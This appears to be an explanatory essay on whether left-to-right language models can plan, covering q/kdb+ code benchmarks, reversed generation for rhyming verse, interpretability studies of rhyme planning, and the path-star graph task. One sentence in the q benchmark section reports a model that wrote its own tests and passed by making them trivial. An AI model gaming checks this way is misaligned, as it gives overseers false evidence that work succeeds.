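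Teodoru preferred an intermediate notation and was building one, called Qython, at the time of the debate. The model writes something close to Python, and a program converts it into q. For arithmetic the conversion is mechanical. The program works out the operands of each operation, then writes the expression under q's right-to-left rule, adding parentheses wherever the left operand is itself an operation. In `0.5*(y + x/y)` every left operand is a single item, so the result is `0.5*y+x%y`. The program converts `0.5*y + x/(2*y)` to `(0.5*y)+x%2*y`, with the parentheses that Claude left out.

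Array code is harder to convert well. Teodoru gave the example of Iverson's test for whether a number is divisible by 11, which in APL is 0=11|-/d for a list of digits d. Here -/d puts a minus sign between the digits. For 121 that is 1-2-1, which APL evaluates from right to left as 1-(2-1) = 0, an alternating sum. The rest of the expression checks that the remainder after division by 11 is 0. Teodoru's Python version takes several lines and has to define a backwards subtraction first. A translator starting from such code would have to recognise the pattern to recover the short APL form.

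A simpler tool was already available. In *Have you tried LLM coding assistants with q/kdb+?*, a thread on KX's forum, a programmer described a server that lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run q and keep trying until the code works. The server doesn't change the order in which the model writes code, but a wrong result such as 2.125 is easy to recognise once the code has run.

### Is the order really to blame?

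In most programming languages, the operation that runs last can be written first. In round(sum(prices)), for example, Python adds up the prices before it rounds the total. Python also allows [i*i for i in range(10)], which uses i before the code that gives it a value. Language models routinely write both constructions.

Writing an expression also differs from evaluating it. A model must do arithmetic to get the leading digit of a sum, but it can write the opening 0.5* from the formula alone, without knowing the value of x%y. The correct q expression even follows the English wording "half of y plus x over y" from left to right.

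The model does have to plan parentheses ahead. In (3*4)+5, it has to open the parenthesis before it has written the plus sign that makes it necessary. The same is true of (3+4)*5 in Python, so q differs in which expressions need parentheses, but not in the kind of planning they require. Claude's mistake may then be partly habit, because 0.5*y+ is a good start to an expression in Python, Java or C. Those who attribute the mistake to evaluation order can reply that round( ) has a closing parenthesis to mark where its argument ends, whereas 0.5* in q applies to everything up to the end of the expression, and no symbol marks this.

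Some idiomatic q depends on code that comes later in the line. One commenter built a 3 × 3 identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, by writing {x=/:x:til x}3. Here til 3 produces the list 0 1 2, x: stores it under the name x, and =/: compares the list with each of its own items. The leftmost x refers to a list that the code to its right creates. The commenter's own point was that programmers and models used to other languages would write nested loops and never think of comparing a list with itself.

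Several commenters thought a shortage of examples was enough to explain the poor results in q, since most q code belongs to financial firms that don't publish it. The Morgan Stanley team gathered code from openly licensed repositories and added KX's documentation. After filtering, they had about 1.6 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 2.3 trillion used to train LLaDA. Programmers also complained of poor results in Rust, Nix and F#, which have ordinary operator precedence.

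One commenter had tested models for years on a private language similar to Forth, in which operators follow their operands. Code in such a language is written in evaluation order, as a reversed q draft would be. The GPT-3 models handled it badly, GPT-4 did fairly well but could still get confused, and Claude Opus 4 had no trouble. If the order of writing were the main obstacle, the early models should have handled this language comparatively well. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that unfamiliar notation was a problem whether or not the code was written in evaluation order, and that stronger models overcame it.

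The third possible cause is density. A single character in q can mean several things depending on what surrounds it, so a small slip changes the whole program. Teodoru developed this idea in a later post, *Don't Force Your LLM to Write Terse [Q/Kdb] Code*, and measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprise per token. To increase a variable by one in Python, the compact `i += 1` had a perplexity of about 38.7, against 10.9 for the longer `i = i + 1`. A reader then asked about `i = 1 + i`, which means the same and is as long as `i = i + 1`. It had a much higher perplexity, so length could not be the explanation. While checking this, Teodoru noticed that the original measurement had omitted the chat format the model was trained to expect. With the format included, the compact version had the lower perplexity, and Teodoru promised a correction.

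### Reading q and writing q

To measure how well models know q, the Morgan Stanley team built a benchmark from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. A Qwen model translated the Python solutions into q, and the team kept those that passed several tests in a q interpreter. In an early run, the model wrote the tests along with the solutions and learned to pass by making the tests trivial, so the team separated the two jobs. The final set has 678 problems, 136 of them held back for testing. The share of test problems that various models, all since superseded, solved at the first attempt was:

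| Model | q to Python | Description to q | Python to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 90.4% | 27.2% | 30.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.2% | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89.0% | 20.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.8% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Evaluation order would explain the gap between reading and writing q, because a model translating from q to Python sees the whole expression before it starts writing. A shortage of q training data would also explain the gap, because these models write Python very well. The exercises are also popular, so a model may recognise the problem and recall a Python solution without working through the q.

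The last column shows that the models wrote correct q hardly more often when given a correct Python solution than when given only a description, and two of them did clearly worse. Python-like code is therefore of little use as an intermediate notation if the model has to convert it to q itself. Qython avoids this problem by using an ordinary program for the conversion.

The team also gave the models four attempts with feedback on each failure, then added a short q reference and some example programs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 31.6% with four independent attempts, 41.9% with feedback, and 68.4% with both feedback and the reference. Claude Opus 4 scored 39.7%, 54.4% and 66.9%, while GPT-4.1 stayed near 3%. The reference didn't change the order in which the models wrote, so the gain from it suggests that much of Claude's difficulty came from not knowing q well enough.

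### Training models on q

The same study fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in three stages. The models first learned to predict the next token in the collected q text, then trained on the benchmark's 542 training problems, and finally underwent reinforcement learning with a reward that rose with the share of tests their code passed. No stage used reversed code or an intermediate notation. The largest model reached 59% at the first attempt, up from 6.6% and 29.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Opus 4. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had solved nothing before training, also ended slightly ahead of Opus 4.

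Writing out reasoning before the code could in principle remove the order problem, but the results were mixed. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning version was better throughout. With 14 billion, it solved a few problems that the direct version missed but scored slightly lower overall.

These results show that a left-to-right model can learn a great deal of q from a modest amount of data. They are weaker evidence about dense q, because the benchmark's solutions are written like Python, with loops and one short operation per line. A statement such as i:i-1 leaves little room for a precedence mistake. The Morgan Stanley team acknowledges that the models were learning a mapping from Python to q, whereas real q code consists mostly of database queries and analytics. Training on raw q text first even seemed to hurt performance on the benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.3% of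 the problems when it trained directly on the exercises, but 37.5% when it first trained on the collected code. For general questions about q, however, the team found that models trained only on the raw text often gave better answers.

In August 2025, KX published a second benchmark, the *Q Evaluation Harness* (QEval), which has 164 problems adapted from HumanEval, OpenAI's set of Python exercises. Morgan Stanley's 32-billion-parameter qqWen led on the first attempt with 45.1%, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 with 43.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 37.7%. With ten attempts per problem, Grok 4 came first with 74.3%. If every problem had been equally hard for Grok 4, ten attempts at 43.4% each would almost always have included a correct one. It evidently failed about a quarter of the problems nearly every time, so its failures were not just occasional precedence errors.

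### The 2026 results

The results were very different a year later. In *How Coding Agents and Frontier Models Reshaped What's Possible in q* (2026), Scott Rich of KX writes that conclusions from 2025 experiments no longer hold. KX has a commercial interest in showing that AI tools work with its language, but the benchmark is open and anyone with a kdb+ licence can run it.

The largest improvement came from coding agents, which run their code, look at the result and revise it. Rich puts the scores at roughly 50% for models answering in one go and more than 80% for agents. KX then wrote "skills", which are advice from experienced q developers in a form agents can load, and the score rose to about 85%. The mistakes Rich singles out have nothing to do with evaluation order. One was starting q wrongly from a script, and another was a stray slash that turned an entire file into a comment.

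Stronger models then had less need for the advice. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.6% without the skills and 95.7% with them, a difference of three problems out of 164. GPT-5.5 still improved with the skills, from 88.4% to 94.5%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.1% with them. Smaller models still lagged, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 37.2% even with the skills. On a harder set of problems that KX is developing, including complex database queries, the best models succeed about 80% of the time. Rich also describes agents struggling to design a gateway that coordinates queries across several processes, an architectural problem that would arise in any language.

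The agents' scores don't prove that writing q from left to right is easy. An agent can write `0.5*y+x%2*y`, get 2.125, and rewrite the line, which gets around the fixed order just as a programmer does by moving the cursor. Scores without an agent are a better test, and they have improved less. With ten attempts per problem, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 80.7%, compared with 74.3% for Grok 4 a year earlier under an older grading program. Rich still lists right-to-left evaluation among the things that make q difficult, alongside overloaded operators, terse syntax and the lack of public code.

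The order of evaluation is therefore at most one of several causes, and the evidence doesn't show how large a part it plays. Neither benchmark varied the order while keeping everything else the same. One could test this directly by training two identical models, one on ordinary q and the other on the same code with its tokens in reverse order, and comparing them on long expressions without parentheses. If Teodoru is right, the second model should make fewer mistakes like Claude's.

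## Writing rhymes with the last word first

Researchers have trained the same system to write lines of verse in both directions, which gives the kind of comparison that is missing for q. Suppose a model has to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line, such as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the words before it, but a model that writes from left to right chooses that word only after writing the rest of the line. "Rabbit" works after "His hunger was like a starving", but after "His hunger was like a raging" the obvious word is "fire", and hardly anything that rhymes with "grab it" will fit.

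A program that checks the rhymes can reject a word that doesn't rhyme and make the model choose again, but it can't identify the last word until the line has ended. By then the model has already written the words leading up to the rhyme.

### Lines written backwards

In *Deep-speare*, Lau, Cohn and colleagues (2018) got around this by generating each line from its last word to its first. They trained a recurrent network on 2,685 sonnets to write four-line stanzas. The network generates the lines themselves in the usual order.

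A second small network scores how well two words rhyme from their spelling alone. It learned this from the sonnets, assuming that the last word of each line rhymes with one of the other three line endings in its stanza. When two lines should rhyme, the program redraws the later ending until the score reaches 0.9. When they should not, it redraws until the score is 0.7 or lower. The program then writes the rest of the line to suit the chosen word. Relying on spelling leads to errors, such as a perfect score of 1 for "blood" and "stood" but only 0.16 for "sky" and "high".

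One of the paper's authors, a professor of English literature, rated 30 stanzas from each source on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The full system scored 4.43 for rhyme, compared with 1.57 for a plain language model and 4.10 for human poets, who break the rules more often. For readability it scored 2.70, about the same as the plain model's 2.77 and far below the poets' 4.80. Crowd workers asked to pick the human stanza from a pair were right 53% of the time when the other stanza came from the full system, which is close to guessing, and 74% of the time when it came from the plain model. Lau and colleagues concluded that the workers were judging by rhyme alone. They reported no test of the rhyme scorer on lines written forwards, so the gain in rhyme can't be credited to the reversal alone.

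Xue, Song and colleagues (2021), in *DeepRapper*, did measure the effect of reversal by itself. Their transformer writes Chinese rap, which often rhymes on several syllables in a row. They reversed the words within each line and kept the lines in order, so that the rhyming words always come at the start. The first word of a reversed line then has to rhyme with the first word of the previous one, the second with the second, and so on. For up to three words, as long as the rhyme has held so far, the program replaces the model's probability p(w) for each word w with

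0.95 × p(w) + 0.05 × π(w)

where π(w) is 1 if w has the same vowel as the word in the same position of the previous line, and 0 otherwise.

When the team removed only the reversal, the share of lines with a correct rhyme fell from 66.95% to 44.58%, but perplexity improved from 5.65 to 3.70 because reversed text is harder to learn. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reversal somewhat, because the system's other aids to rhyme were designed for reversed lines. For example, the system numbers each word by its distance from the start of the line, so in forward order the rhyming word's number changes with the length of the line.

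### Reversal with and without a target rhyme

*Songs Across Borders* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2023) offers a cleaner comparison of forward and backward generation, using a system that translates English song lyrics into Chinese. Human translators of rhymed verse have long chosen the last word first and worked backwards so that the rhyme doesn't sound forced. The team copied this by fine-tuning a pretrained translation model on Chinese lines with the word order reversed, leaving the English unchanged. They also trained a version on Chinese lines in their normal order.

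Both versions received the line's target syllable count, which gave the forward model information about where the line would end. The researchers controlled the rhyme either by raising the scores of rhyming words during generation or by putting the desired rhyme in the prompt. They ran each test with the rhyme that the human translation used, and again with a random rhyme, which is harder because it may not suit the meaning. The table shows the percentage of lines that ended in the desired rhyme.

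| Rhyme control | Human translation's rhyme, forward | Human translation's rhyme, reversed | Random rhyme, forward | Random rhyme, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 43.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Raised scores | 83.2 | 87.0 | 80.9 | 79.3 |
| Rhyme in the prompt | 94.9 | 99.2 | 84.0 | 96.8 |

Reversal did little on its own, and most of the improvement came from telling the model which rhyme to aim for. A forward model that knew the rhyme and the length hit the target 94.9% of the time. Reversal helped a lot only with awkward rhymes, where it cut failures from 16% to about 3%.

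Reversing the model also made it easier to choose a good rhyme. The program runs one step of the reversed model with no rhyme requested, which gives a probability for every possible last word. Adding up these probabilities within each rhyme class shows which rhymes suit the line, and combining the results across several lines gives the best rhyme for a whole passage. A forward model cannot compute these probabilities efficiently, as in the earlier example of texts that end in "love".

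Five students with a background in music rated the translations from 1 to 5. Here too, adding rhyme control lowered the scores for faithfulness to the meaning (from 4.15 to 3.91) and naturalness (from 4.03 to 3.72), but the overall rating as a singable translation rose from 3.24 to 3.46.

### The rhyme word as a label

Reversing the text loses much of what a pretrained model has learned. DeepRapper found no pretrained model that wrote in reverse, so it pretrained its own on song lyrics. Without that pretraining, the model's perplexity rose from 5.65 to 28.69.

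Pasini, López-Ávila and colleagues (2024), in *Encoder-Decoder Framework for Interactive Free Verses with Generation with Controllable High-Quality Rhyming*, kept the normal word order and put a copy of the rhyme word in front of the line. In this notation, the second line of the carrot couplet would be

A: rabbit | His hunger was like a starving rabbit

where A is the line's letter in the rhyme scheme. The model chooses "rabbit" before anything else and then writes the line from left to right towards it. An ordinary program inserts the letters according to the scheme the user wants and can delete the labels afterwards. The label is in effect a one-word scratchpad.

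The team fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model from Google, on English song lyrics with and without the labels. Each version produced 20 candidates, and a program kept the one that best matched the rhyme scheme. With the labels, 89.8% of the line pairs that should rhyme did, compared with 35.4% without them. A right-to-left version reached only about half. The labels also increased unwanted rhymes, from 3.7% to 11.7% of the pairs that should not rhyme.

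A smaller model trained from scratch with the same labels rhymed even better, at 94.1%, but its lyrics made less sense. Three students rated how meaningful the lyrics were on a scale of 1 to 3. The pretrained model scored 2.19, the one trained from scratch 1.69, and human lyrics 2.43. The students took the pretrained model's lyrics for human work 57% of the time and the other model's 23% of the time. Pretraining therefore helped little with rhyme but a lot with meaning, which explains why Pasini and colleagues wanted to keep the normal word order. The method worked less well when a single model covered 13 languages, with 54.8% of the intended rhymes correct in English and 24.1% in Finnish.

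### A rhyme word represented before the line begins

All these systems are built on the assumption that a forward model needs help to prepare for its rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this assumption on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They expected the model to write each line without planning its ending and to pick a rhyming word only at the last moment.

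They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using 30 million "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a rhyming sound. They could then trace which features contributed to a given output. When the model completed the carrot couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break after "grab it", before it wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated them, and they helped to produce "rabbit" at the end.

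Activity alone doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, so the researchers intervened on the features. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that with the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The comparison with a starving animal disappeared too, so the change affected the whole line and not just its last word. Adding a feature for "green", taken from another poem, could make the model end the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found that such interventions worked only at the line break.

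This disproves the strong claim that a model writing from left to right cannot plan. The causal mask still lets the model compute a likely later word from the text it already has. Here "grab it" is enough to suggest both "rabbit" and "habit". The two prime factors discussed earlier are different, because the preceding text does not determine them.

The study doesn't show how often such planning happens. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model didn't always plan or because their tool missed some features. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

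### Planning or improvising

A model can find a rhyme without planning. When it reaches the end of the second line, it can attend to "grab it" in the first line and pick a word that rhymes. Researchers therefore distinguish between forward planning, where an early internal representation leads to a particular later word, and backward planning, where the representation also shapes the words in between to lead up to it. Writing "a powerful habit" in place of "a starving rabbit" is evidence of backward planning, because the word before the rhyme changes too.

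*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tests for planning with two conditions. A feature must point to a word that comes later in the output. Suppressing that feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token between that token and the later word, and remove the later word altogether. If the feature matters only just before the word appears, the model is improvising. The team excluded cases where the word was already in the prompt or where the intervention produced gibberish.

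They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes. No feature met both conditions at any step. Some features responded to the sounds and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", but those for "habit" had an effect only at the final word, so Gemma had apparently combined the two cues there.

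The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Asked to sort a list of pairs by their second item, it wrote a comma after the list's name instead of closing the bracket, because it would need an instruction containing the number 1. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", it closed the bracket and the program failed its test. Of the 60 tasks the model solved, the researchers' method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive for the other 36. These numbers are small, and the paper describes only one couplet in detail, so the result for verse shows that a model can rhyme without planning, but it doesn't rule out that small models sometimes plan rhymes.

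### Is planning universal?

Maar and colleagues reached a much more generous conclusion in January 2026, writing that planning is universal and begins at 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used simple averages rather than training a network to find features. For each model, they averaged the internal activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", then did the same for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 to get a vector, which they could add at a single position to push the model from one rhyme to the other.

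The test covered ten groups of rhyming words and 20 pairs of groups, with 1,000 couplets generated for each condition. In nearly all the models, the push changed the rhyme about as reliably as the models rhymed without it, and it also changed earlier words in the line. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After a push towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

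To check whether the words in between lead to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in that word. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", for instance, it might still write "trick", even without the first line, which ended in "brick". All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions did better.

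Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a family that Maar and colleagues also tested. Given 985 opening lines, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When they strengthened the features for a different rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

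They then tested for backward planning. They took the lines the model had written with and without the push, removed the last word from each, and let the model complete both while pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered line to suit the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more often when completing that line, but it found it about equally often with both. The internal traces fit this result. Near the end of the second line, features that mark the approaching line end cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line, so the model writes most of the second line with little preparation.

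Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Maar and colleagues test whether the second line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, which even a small amount of preparation can do. Hanna and Ameisen test whether one line prepares for the new rhyme better than another while the push is still on, and the push may hide a small effect. Maar and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, two attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) carried 59% to 93% of the push's effect in four couplets. These heads drew information from the first line throughout the second but usually influenced the choice of words only towards its end. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in the larger Qwen models that prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", but not a whole line. Both studies are therefore compatible with modest planning that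 covers the last few words.

Planning one word ahead is easier to measure. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time in such sentences, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Maar and colleagues also found that pushing a model towards a different noun changed its choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. The noun therefore influences the article even in small models, although they may not reliably choose the correct one.

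### Where the plan sits

Claude 3.5 Haiku stored its candidate rhyme words at the line break. In *Where's the Plan?* (May 2026), Ma and Rui looked for the same arrangement in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from the activity at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest models of each family, and the signal generally grew with model size.

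They then tested whether the models use this information. They ran a model on two nearly identical openings, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", and copied the activity at one position from the second run into the first. If the model stores its planned rhyme at that position, the next line should rhyme with "fear". In one successful case, the next line began "and hoped that" and ended "someone would appear".

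Copying the activity at the line break worked only in Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, where up to 63% of the new lines used the swapped rhyme. In the other models it had almost no effect, even where probes could detect the rhyme at that position. Copying the activity at the rhyme word worked in nearly all but the smallest models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which used the new rhyme up to 86% of the time. In Gemma, the effect moved from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer. The estimates come from only five pairs of openings, so the 63% has a wide margin, from 48% to 78%.

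This result weakens some of the evidence for universal planning. Replacing "fright" with "fear" inside the model will change the rhyme whether or not the model plans, because a model that improvises also uses that word to choose its rhyme. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in all their models by intervening at the last word of the first line, but intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Their stronger evidence is the change in the words before the rhyme, which Ma and Rui did not measure. A model could also plan without storing the plan at the line break, by using the rhyme word directly to shape the whole line.

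It is unclear why only some models develop the ability. Size can't be the only factor, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama lacks the transfer that the smaller Gemma has. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to choose "an" before "accountant" gets the right article from the training text anyway. A model trained by reinforcement learning has to continue from its own words, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

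The programming tasks provide a little evidence about how instruction training affects planning. Gemma-2-2B without instruction training solved all 11 tasks that the trained version solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 that involved planning. It planned towards the wrong token in some of the tasks it failed. In one, it had features for both the "2" that the correct formula needed and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

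## Finding a path by starting from the goal

A line of verse can end in many acceptable ways, so it is hard to tell whether a model planned the ending or improvised it well. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task that has exactly one right answer and needs planning at only one point. Three language models did no better than guessing when they wrote the path forwards, but solved most versions of the task when they wrote it backwards. Later researchers found ways to teach models the forward version, but disagree about why it is hard.

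### The path-star task

A path-star graph consists of several separate paths, called arms, that start from one central node. Suppose the centre is 7 and the two arms are 7-3-9 and 7-5-2. The model reads the connections, or edges, as pairs in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal:

5 2 | 7 3 | 3 9 | 7 5 / 7 2 =

The correct continuation is 7 5 2. Since 7 has edges to both 3 and 5, a model writing forwards must work out which arm ends in 2 before it writes the token after 7. A model writing backwards never has a choice, because the only edge into 2 comes from 5 and the only edge into 5 comes from 7.

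Longer arms make the forward choice harder. If the correct arm is 7-5-8-4-2, the model has to trace back from 2 to 4 to 8 to 5 before it can write the 5. The tiny graph needs only one such step, and Bachmann and Nagarajan expect models to learn cases that short easily. Their experiments used arms of at least five nodes, counting the centre.

They trained each model on 200,000 graphs with random labels from 0 to 99, then tested it on new graphs with the same number and length of arms. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which processes text with a running memory instead of attention. With up to ten arms, all three learned to reproduce the training answers, but on new graphs with d arms their accuracy was about 1/d, the same as picking an arm at random and following it to the end. Accuracy was 48.5% to 49.8% with two arms of five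 nodes, and 19.1% to 20.2% with five arms of the same length.

### How training can lead to guessing

Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to teacher forcing. When the model has to predict the 8 in 7 5 8 4 2 during training, it has already received the correct 7 5. It only needs to find the edge that begins with 5 and copy the node at the other end. It can find the 4 from the 8 in the same way, and it can copy the 2, which is the goal, from the question. This shortcut always works in training, so more data does not discourage it. They call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

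That leaves only the 5, which the model has to predict after seeing just the 7. The 7 has an edge to every arm, so the loss on the 5 is the only remaining signal for learning to trace a path back from the goal. This signal also doesn't reward partial progress, because a model that gets only two of the three lookups right ends up at an unrelated node.

Suppose the model has ten candidate operations for each lookup, such as "find this node in the list and take the token two places earlier". Three lookups give 1,000 combinations, and the 18 lookups in a 20-node arm give 10^18. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first token alone grows exponentially with the number of steps.

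One of those assumptions is doubtful here, because every step in this task is the same. The paper acknowledges that a learner that tends to repeat a single operation would have only ten possibilities to try, and that a transformer might also find a parallel method. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the path-star task itself is hard, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

### Tests of the explanation

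To test for the shortcut, the researchers made a random neighbour of the centre the first node of the answer and let the model continue. With up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end 95.9% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This confirms that they had learned to copy edges, although even a good planner has no correct way to continue from a wrong first node. Accumulating errors played little part, since the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with hardly any mistakes when given the right first node.

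The researchers then removed the difficult choice by having the models write the path from goal to start. Reversing the order also helps with addition. In another version, they kept the normal order but replaced the correct earlier nodes with identical dummy tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy from. The table shows the percentage of test paths that GPT-2 Large got entirely right.

| Arms | Nodes per arm | Forward | Reversed | Forward, answers hidden |
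|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The two models trained from scratch also learned the reversed task with up to 10 arms, but not 20. Hiding the answers helped them much less. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. In most failures, the models could not even fit the training data.

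When hiding the answers worked, GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones. To write the first node correctly, it had to work out the whole path and store it internally. A model that writes forwards can therefore learn to trace the path backwards, at least on small graphs, even though ordinary training had not taught it to.

### What a decoder-only model can express

GPT-2 Large started from pretrained weights, so its success does not show whether a decoder-only model can solve the task for arms of any length. Frydenlund (2024) proved in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* that a large enough one can. The proof is a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, so some transformer can run the program and solve the task.

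Without a causal mask, a program can pass the name of each arm's last node back along the arm, one edge at a time, until it reaches the node next to the centre. The correct arm is the one whose last node is the goal. A decoder-only model needs a more complicated program, because information can only move to later positions in the shuffled list. If 8 4 comes after 4 2, the model can copy the goal's name from 4 2 to 8 4. If 8 4 comes first, the model has to join the two edges at 4 2, so it needs two rules instead of one. The simplest programs also need more layers as the arms get longer.

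Small decoder-only models did not learn such a solution in training. Frydenlund trained them on 2 million graphs with two to five arms, 11 times for each setting, and none learned the original task. They also failed when they had to predict only the first node after the centre. In that version the model has no later nodes to copy, so the shortcut can't be actively blocking the solution. At most, the shortcut removes help that the later nodes might have given during training.

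The order of the input mattered a great deal. When the edges of each arm stayed together and the question came before the graph, every run succeeded. When the question came after the graph, all 11 runs succeeded with two arms, but only one succeeded with five. However, keeping each arm's edges together makes the task much easier, because a model can find the goal in the list and look back a fixed number of places.

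Models that read the graph without a causal mask also did better on the original shuffled version. A model with no mask anywhere learned the task in almost every run when Frydenlund used a larger network and showed each graph with two different goals. A model that reads the graph without a mask but writes its answer from left to right, trained with ordinary teacher forcing, succeeded in up to 5 of 11 runs on graphs with three arms. Teacher forcing alone is therefore not enough to cause the failure.

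### Training on easier versions of the problem

A year later, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reported several ways to teach the task to decoder-only models. The training program generated 100 million new graphs over the course of training and used no more labels than the graph had nodes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes some of the gap between papers' scores to whether they used newly generated graphs or the original fixed set of 200,000, which is harder to learn from. Even with newly generated graphs, ordinary training failed on a graph of just nine nodes.

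The changes that worked gave the model easier versions of the same problem. For example, Frydenlund hid some of the earlier answer nodes at random. If the 5 in 7 5 8 4 2 is blank, the model can find the 8 only by going back from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8, which is the original problem with one fewer step. Letting the question name any node on the arm as the goal had a similar effect, since the model needs only one lookup to find the 5 when the goal is 8. So did mixing arms of different lengths. Models trained on certain graphs with branching arms also learned to solve ordinary path-star graphs, although training directly on ordinary graphs had failed.

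Another method changes the loss so that the model has to rank the remaining nodes of the correct path in order, above all other nodes. After the 7, the model then receives a training signal about 8, 4 and 2 as well as 5. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested a related idea and found that, of the training objectives it compared, only predicting the order of upcoming tokens led to perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of five nodes.

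Frydenlund concludes that a model has to learn the task in pieces, and that ordinary training prevents this by revealing too much. Models still learn the task when the goals or the arm lengths vary, even though the shortcut remains available, so blocking the shortcut isn't essential.

One experiment suggests that the main difficulty is following several edges internally without writing down the nodes in between, rather than choosing between arms. The model first had to write a scratchpad that paired the first node of every arm with its last node, sorted by label. It learned to pick out the first nodes and put them in order, but it usually couldn't match them with the ends of their arms. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task, even though going from one end of an arm to the other involves no choice. The models easily learned a scratchpad that listed the arm in reverse, where each step follows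 a single edge.

None of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably as the number or length of the arms grew, and the largest graphs had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm. Frydenlund rightly argues that success on small graphs is enough to refute the claim that next-token training cannot teach the task. But Bachmann and Nagarajan had themselves listed exceptions and made the weaker claim that next-token training may be relatively inefficient, which these results don't rule out.

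Researchers also disagree about whether the difficulty with the path-star task extends to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would learn to work out a plot's resolution from its backstory, but not to decide on the backstory before writing the opening conflict. They didn't test this. Frydenlund doubts that the problem carries over to complex tasks, because small changes make the path-star task learnable.

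### Diffusion models start at the goal

A masked diffusion model can fill in its answer in any order, so it does not have to begin with the difficult node. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained such a model, which solved the star graph with 100% accuracy. A left-to-right model scored 50%, no better than guessing in their setting. Adding copies of the training texts with all tokens reversed didn't help the left-to-right model, which then scored 49%. Reversing the whole text puts the path before the graph, so the model cannot use the graph to work out the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan had reversed only the path, so the graph still came first.

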